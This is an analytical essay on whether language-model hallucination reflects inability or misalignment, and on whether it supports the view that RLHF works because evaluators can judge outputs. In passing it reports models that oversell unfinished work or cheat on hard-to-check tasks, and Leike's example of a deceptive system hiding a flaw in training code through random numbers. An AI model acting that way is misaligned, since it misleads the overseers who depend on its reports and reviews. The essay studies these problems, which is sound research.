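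In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they had tried. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every question it could answer ranked above every one it couldn't. The same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding those tasks to the training raised the last two scores to 0.88 and 0.85. A predictor trained only on trivia may therefore do much worse on other tasks than the model could if it were trained on them.

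The predictor might also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

The models did not reliably use the signal they had. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test, the largest model chose it too rarely, even after seeing 20 worked examples. This model had not been trained on human feedback, so raters could not have taught it to avoid that option.

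Feedback training made one model look badly calibrated, but dividing the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5 mostly fixed this on three tests. When the model chooses between two options, this division lowers a 95% probability to 76%. The same adjustment worked on all three tests, so the training had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information behind it. Heavier training might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't fix.

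### Familiar names and default refusals

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default and causes the model to respond that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people, which suppress this default refusal. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

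A hallucination can occur when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals for players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening these signals could make a chat model invent facts about unfamiliar things or refuse to answer questions about familiar ones. They found the signals using the base model, so they suggest that chat training reused a mechanism from pretraining.

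The Karpathy answer is hard to classify. The model lacked the fact, and the mechanism that should have kept it from answering responded to the familiar name. If the model had no other mechanism available, this was a capability failure, because it had no way to detect that it lacked the answer. But a better signal may have existed elsewhere in the model, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

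### A signal too weak to prevent an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer more direct evidence that models can detect a problem and answer anyway. They gave ten open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of two possible first tokens:

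$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

z_answer is the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer, and z_abstain is the equivalent score for an abstention. The sign of Δ matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. Δ also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average score of 0.81 on the same scale from chance to perfect. But in 27% of the unanswerable cases, its sign still indicated an answer.

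The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

The table shows the results when the researchers strengthened each group, and when they trained a small classifier to make the decision from the activity of both groups. The classifier's figure in the last column is an estimate based on its overall accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

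| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Let the trained classifier decide | 12.7% | about 25% |

Strengthening either group mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. The classifier did better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%, so the models contained information that they had not used well in their own decisions. But most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, and answers to unanswerable questions fell by only about five percentage points. A stricter cut-off would presumably prevent more of these answers but add some needless refusals.

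Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model that detects a missing paragraph may still fail to detect that it never learned someone's birthday.

### Decoding a signal and using it

Researchers often look for self-knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about that property, but researchers used labels to train the probe, and the model may have no way to use the same information to make a decision. A probe can also depend on a narrow pattern. For example, the probe that detected invented citations succeeded where a probe for general truth did not.

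Interventions such as the one that made Claude say Batkin played chess add evidence about causes, because changing the model's internal activity changes its answer. They don't show that this activity is reliable enough to guide the model on ordinary questions. Showing that would require testing whether using the activity improves the model's decisions on new questions without causing too many needless refusals.

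Terven and colleagues' answer-checking component shows that a model's uncertainty can be decodable without being usable. They trained the component from a copy of the answering model, Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.78 when the original model judged its own answers. Rescaling the original model's judgements with the same training labels did not produce this gain, so the component had learned something missing from those judgements. On a second set of questions, the uncertainty was still decodable, with a score of 0.79 against the original model's 0.65, but it was not yet usable. The component was supposed to release only answers with an estimated chance of being right above 65% or 85%, depending on the setting, but 43% of the answers it released on this set were wrong.

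### Knowing both facts and choosing wrongly

A model can also have the relevant facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* introduced TrapQA in July 2026 to test for this. Most of its questions describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. For each of the 2,925 questions, the researchers also asked the model separately about the deciding fact, once for each scientist.

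| Model | Reasoning setting | Comparisons wrong | Share of those errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% |

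Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain many of these errors, but it still mattered, because every model erred more often when it got at least one of the separate questions wrong. Gemini's high percentages are less striking than they look. It made few errors overall, and it answered both separate questions correctly about 97% of the time, so most of its errors were bound to come from those cases.

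The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so they were not simply choosing the more famous one. The researchers suspect that the models follow strong associations between particular people and facts. TrapQA's other questions test everyday associations. For example, many models advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

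When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and was at most 3.4% in the others. More reasoning also helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably. By the Codex paper's broad definition, these models were often capable of the right choice. It is less clear whether they could tell when they were wrong. The researchers tried six detectors on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using its internal activity or the consistency of its answers, but these scored 0.53 to 0.66, little better than chance.

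These errors look more like a robustness failure than dishonesty. The Codex researchers tried to rule out such failures, in which a particular kind of question causes the model to make mistakes. TrapQA also forces a choice between two options, so it can't show whether a model would have abstained, and it doesn't test whether models make things up in open-ended answers.

Codex is the clearest example of a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. It solved problems correctly or incorrectly depending on the code placed before them. Researchers could test facts in a similar way by asking a question once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken belief attached. If the model answers correctly the first time but agrees with the user the second time, the error was not caused by a missing fact.

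### Inability, dishonesty or indifference

Hallucination looks like a capability failure in that a model can't report a fact it never learned, such as a birthday missing from its training data, and can't reliably tell what it has learned. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged their own answers better, as one would expect if hallucination were partly a matter of ability. But a model doesn't need the missing fact to say honestly that it doesn't know. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions it would have got wrong until researchers told it to guess, and a small change in reward made other models abstain far more often. So although limited ability explains why the answer would be wrong, it often doesn't explain why the model answers instead of abstaining.

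Those who see hallucination as a failure of honesty can point to models that answer questions despite containing signs that they don't know the answer. The strength of this argument depends on what honesty means. Kadavath and colleagues use the word to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and the absence of deception, so by their definition any poorly calibrated model falls short. In a narrower sense, dishonesty means saying something that contradicts what one believes. A signal that a trained classifier can extract is weak evidence of a belief, especially if the rest of the network barely responds to it. When a familiar name switches off Claude's refusal, the model is mistaken about what it knows, not hiding its ignorance.

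The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the program's output is bullshit, rather than lying or hallucination, because the program cannot care about truth and its designers built it to produce text that looks like a truthful statement. They use the term in Harry Frankfurt's sense. He thought that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries defines soft bullshit as anything "produced without regard for the truth", while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise.

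Their best argument is that the same process can produce both true and false answers. A pretrained model completes "PGGB stands for" in much the same way whether or not the abbreviation appeared in its training data. Anthropic also uses Frankfurt's term, "bullshit", for cases where Claude gave the cosine of a large number and claimed to have calculated it, although the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

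But the argument proves less about current assistants than about pretraining. Claude declines to answer about Batkin and answers about Jordan because of internal differences that track what it has learned, and training can strengthen that link. Hicks and colleagues could fairly reply that responding to such signals isn't the same as caring about truth. For deciding what to change in training, though, whether a model's answers depend on these signals matters more than whether it cares about truth. Calling every output bullshit also fails to distinguish a model that admits it doesn't know who Batkin is from one that invents a sport for him.

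The evidence best fits a mixture of alignment and capability failures. The Karpathy answer seems to come from an inability to recognise ignorance, the answers to unanswerable questions often look avoidable, and TrapQA's errors come largely from poor use of stored facts. But this view predicts little until someone measures the proportions. The classification can also change with the test method, because a new prompt or a short round of fine-tuning may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed.

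### Which errors raters could have prevented

When raters miss errors, training can teach a model only those failures it could have avoided. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions that look familiar and 1,000 that look unfamiliar. It would answer 90% of the familiar ones correctly and only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, but it can't tell which of the familiar ones it would get right. A detected error loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.3, as in the earlier calculation.

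| Errors that raters catch | What the model does best to answer | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Familiar questions only | 100 |
| 35% | All questions | 1,000 |

The errors that raters miss cause 900 of the false answers, all on unfamiliar questions. The other 100 would remain even if raters caught every error. To avoid them, the model would have to give up 900 correct answers as well, learn the missing facts, or get better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

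However, an avoidable failure does not have to come from raters, because binary grading would also lead this model to answer all 2,000 questions. Showing that a model could have said "I don't know" is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Training also changes which errors a model can avoid. Kadavath and colleagues' models needed examples of their own successes and failures before they could predict which questions they would get right. Careful feedback might teach some of the same skill. If it does, a model also loses a chance to learn that skill when a rater misses an error. Careful checking could help with TrapQA's errors too, because if a model sometimes makes the right comparison, training can reinforce that answer.

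Researchers could estimate how much hallucination might come from errors that raters missed by collecting false answers from ordinary conversations and retesting the model on each one. They would ask for the relevant facts separately, sample the answer many times, and offer credit for abstaining. The share of errors the model could avoid under these conditions would be a rough upper limit on the share caused by raters' mistakes during training.

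## Whether hallucination supports the evaluator-advantage explanation

Hallucination may also bear on why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. RLHF helped turn models that continued a text into assistants that follow instructions and usually keep a civil tone. According to the evaluator-advantage explanation, it succeeded because human evaluators can still judge the outputs of models less able than themselves. If this is right, RLHF should begin to fail as models surpass their evaluators, and hallucination could be an early example.

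### Who holds it

Several researchers hold something close to this view. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, compared aligning the models of the time to playing a game on easy mode, because they were not yet smarter than people. He repeated the comparison in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) and added that people could still read and understand what models wrote. Evan Hubinger, who like Leike works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read the transcript, see what went wrong and fix it. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, likewise stresses that current techniques rely on human supervision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects much to break once models are far beyond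 human ability, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

Research on scalable oversight starts from the same concern and looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to judge. Casper and colleagues cite work by Bowman and others arguing that human feedback alone will not be enough to supervise superhuman systems. Paul Christiano, who helped popularise RLHF, and Ajeya Cotra, who warned that models might pander to their evaluators, have also mainly asked when human judgement will stop being enough.

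None of these writers quite states the evaluator-advantage explanation, though. They argue that human judgement works for now and may fail later, which doesn't imply that RLHF has worked because evaluators are more capable than the models. They also don't base their argument on hallucination.

Leike's main principle is also different. It holds that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He points out that a research paper may take more than a thousand hours to write, while its reviewers spend about twelve hours on it in total, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Reviewers can therefore judge work without being more capable than the people who wrote it. Leike also gives examples of products that buyers can't evaluate. Someone who buys a nutritional supplement would need laboratory equipment to check that it contains what the label promises, and the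 market is full of poor ones. Anyone who thinks hallucination comes from errors that raters miss could make a similar argument about invented facts.

In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, Leike lists judgements that developers can for now pay people to make, including whether a statement is true. So one of the researchers closest to the explanation thinks evaluators can still judge facts, while the argument from hallucination works only if they can't.

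### The argument from hallucination

The argument runs as follows:

1. RLHF works where evaluators can judge the answers.
2. It fails on factual claims, where they cannot.
3. The evaluators' ability to judge therefore explains why it works.

The claim that RLHF works where evaluators can judge is roughly right, but it has exceptions. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and others in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Leike notes that the task isn't hard for humans and that the model wasn't superhuman at it. Help from a model let people find 50% more flaws, and he suspects that the evaluators weren't very careful. People can therefore have an advantage over a model without using that advantage. When InstructGPT worked from a supplied text, OpenAI's raters noticed many of the details it invented,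 yet RLHF left more of these inventions than fine-tuning alone did.

The claim that RLHF fails on facts because evaluators cannot judge them is weaker. InstructGPT repeated fewer common misconceptions after RLHF. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most factual errors, but people with enough time and a search engine can check many short claims.

Hallucination was also already common when people were better than models at almost everything. InstructGPT's raters could reason and plan better than it could, so if general ability were what mattered, hallucination should have been rarest then. The advantage must therefore depend on whether a particular rater can find out, with the time and tools available, that a particular claim is false. A model that reasons worse than a ten-year-old may still have read about more small towns than any geographer, and a student with a reference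 book can correct a professor's dates.

This version of the explanation is more plausible, but it no longer supports the simple forecast that RLHF will fail once a model surpasses people in general ability. Under this version, whether RLHF fails depends on whether the model's individual answers become harder to check.

### How far hallucination shifts the odds

Even if missed errors contribute to hallucination, it may be poor evidence for the explanation, because other causes would produce it anyway. Let E be the fact that models trained with RLHF still hallucinate, H₁ the evaluator-advantage explanation and H₂ a rival explanation of RLHF's success. Bayes' rule gives

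$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The evidence favours the evaluator-advantage explanation only to the extent that hallucination is more likely under it than under the rival.

A rival explanation attributes most of the success of feedback training to pretraining. Leike observes that language models come with detailed knowledge of human preferences and values, and that InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 comparisons. Feedback may work because it draws out behaviour that the model has already learned from human text. If so, a few thousand comparisons can teach a model to be polite, because it has read many polite replies, but they can't teach it a birthday it has never read. Like the evaluator-advantage explanation, this one predicts success with manners and failure with obscure facts, but it doesn't depend on what evaluators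 can judge.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the other causes matter. Suppose grading that rewards guesses and the gaps left by pretraining each have a 70% chance of being enough to cause widespread hallucination on their own. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. Raters miss errors whichever explanation is true, so suppose also that missed errors have an 80% chance of being enough if the evaluator-advantage explanation is true and a 30% chance if the rival is.

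| Possible causes of hallucination | P(E) under evaluator advantage | P(E) under the rival | Ratio | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors only | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| Missed errors, pretraining and grading | 0.982 | 0.937 | 1.05 | 51% |

Hallucination provides almost no evidence for the evaluator-advantage explanation, because the other two causes could also produce it. It would be fairly good evidence if raters missing errors were the only possible cause.

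This result depends mainly on the 91%. If the other causes are enough to produce hallucination 91% of the time under both explanations, the ratio can't be higher than 1/0.91, or about 1.10, whatever one assumes about raters, because no probability can exceed 1. The real figure is unknown but probably high, since models make things up before anyone rates them and can keep guessing after training in which an answer key catches every wrong answer.

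More specific findings can move the odds further. Models still invent things that raters could easily look up. Suppose this has a probability of 0.3 under the evaluator-advantage explanation and 0.6 under the rival. Multiplying 1.05 by 0.3/0.6 gives about 0.52, which lowers the 50% prior to 34%. False claims fell sharply in experiments that gave the checker documents, which supports the evaluator-advantage explanation. But the most successful of these experiments also gave full reward for "I don't know", so the rival predicts much of that improvement too.

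### Hallucination as models improve

If hallucination came mainly from raters losing their advantage over models, it should grow as models overtake their raters, unless the tools for checking improve as well. Testing this requires scores from a series of models on the same test. The research group Epoch AI runs the SimpleQA Verified test of Haas and colleagues on new models, but its scores no longer help because it has told models not to abstain since August 2026.

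The test by Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers is more useful. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions and told models that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives the top result from a little later, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gives the one from shortly before the company removed the easier questions in October 2026. The table shows the model with the highest net score each time. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published scores.

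| Period | Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| Before October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | – | at most 28% | – |
| Late 2026 (harder questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

As models became more capable, the share of wrong answers rose at first and then fell to well under half of its original level, even though the last set of questions was harder. The best models knew more, so they had fewer occasions to guess.

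The last column is a better measure of bluffing, and it shows no steady trend, though some changes are very large. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, while the best Gemini 4 models in late 2026 did so for 4%. Google's raters can hardly have become so much more capable than its models in about a year. A change in what training rewards is a more likely explanation, though better automatic checkers could also have contributed.

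*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar jump after putting the same obscure questions to 201 models. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, the GPT-4.1 models gave wrong answers to 98–99%, and GPT-5 mini and nano to only 3–4%. Yet Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for the full GPT-5 on their own test. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that even models of the same generation can differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer rather than none.

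Li also separates knowledge from other abilities. Among open models, factual accuracy rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in which a model stores what it has learned), but hardly rose with release date after accounting for size. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size, but they don't know a greater number of obscure facts. Li regularly asks models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. The simplest explanation is that the newer model had stored the names, not that someone had checked its answers more carefully.

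Invented references have also become less common in at least one family of models. On the same research questions, Fan and colleagues counted 299 incorrect references from GPT-5 and 166 from GPT-5.2. With extended reasoning, the number fell from 223 to 152. These are counts rather than rates, so they could also fall if the newer model cited fewer sources.

Models have improved least in a case where checking is easy. Programmers install software packages by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can look up a name in a public registry within seconds. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names did not exist. The rate was 3.59% for the best of the older models and averaged 5.2% for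 the older commercial models.

Open models improved much more than commercial ones. They averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, but DeepSeek V3.2, the open model Churilov tested, had a rate of 4.8%. Commercial models may have improved even less than the figures suggest, or not at all, because Churilov removed false alarms that had raised the rates by about a quarter under an earlier method. Some of the five models Churilov tested were small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

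These results fit neither version of the explanation well. If general ability mattered, the rate should have risen as models improved. If the rater's ability to check the particular output mattered, invented package names should have almost disappeared. Raters may not have looked the names up, but then they would have had another advantage they didn't use.

None of these trends can refute the explanation outright, because checking has improved too. Developers now have search tools, model-written critiques and automatic fact checkers, so evaluators may have kept pace with the models on factual claims. Testing this would require measuring both how often each generation of models hallucinates and how often evaluators catch it.

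Other kinds of behaviour have also improved as models became more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes better alignment on several measures, including how closely models follow their developers' specifications, but warns that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did much better than earlier models in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. He credits much of this to simple interventions, such as small sets of targeted training data. We would expect this if developers can fix the problems they can measure, whether or not they are more capable than the model overall.

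### What defenders can reply

Defenders can reply that they were always talking about individual outputs, and the texts partly support this. Hubinger's argument depends on whether a person can review a transcript directly, and Leike's depends on whether people can understand what a model has written. Neither requires raters to outperform the model at everything. But if defenders reply this way, they can no longer say that hallucination shows what happens when models surpass people, because an unchecked birthday is only evidence of what happens when nobody looks it up. They also need a way to tell which outputs are checkable before they see where RLHF succeeds. Otherwise they could decide whether an output was checkable by whether RLHF succeeded on it, which would make the explanation circular.

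They can also argue that binary grading is a failure of evaluation, because the test's designers failed to specify what they wanted. The best support for this reply comes from outside the research on hallucination. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models often oversell unfinished work and sometimes cheat, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. It suggests that the main cause is how developers grade such tasks during training. Poor grading and difficulty in checking are hard to separate in this case, because it is hard to write a good scoring rule for work that nobody can assess quickly.

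This is better evidence for the evaluator-advantage explanation than hallucination is, but it rests mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually demanding tasks. Even on those tasks, some failures were easy to detect, because when the researcher asked whether the model had completed all the instructions, it typically answered that it had not.

The reply doesn't work for short factual questions, because the grader already has the right answer. A more capable evaluator would reach the same verdicts, and only a change in the points awarded would stop the model from guessing. If defenders stretched "evaluator advantage" to cover the choice of points, almost any bad behaviour that training rewards would count as a failure of evaluation, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against the explanation.

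The last reply is that the harder cases are still to come. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is finding a good way to measure whether an advanced AI is aligned, since nobody can safely test it by releasing it where it could do serious harm. Leike compares training on work that people no longer understand to improving a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. He also warns that evaluation may be much harder when the author of the work is trying to deceive the evaluator. A malicious system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling only the code's random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

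This concern may well be justified, and models have become considerably more capable since Leike and Hubinger wrote. But hallucination is a poor test of it, because a birthday is equally easy to look up whether a strong or a weak model gets it wrong. The fall in false answers is therefore not very reassuring, since a model that has stopped inventing birthdays may still write a proof or a safety plan with a mistake that none of its evaluators can find. Experiments on scalable oversight are more relevant, because some deliberately use questions that non-experts struggle to grade.
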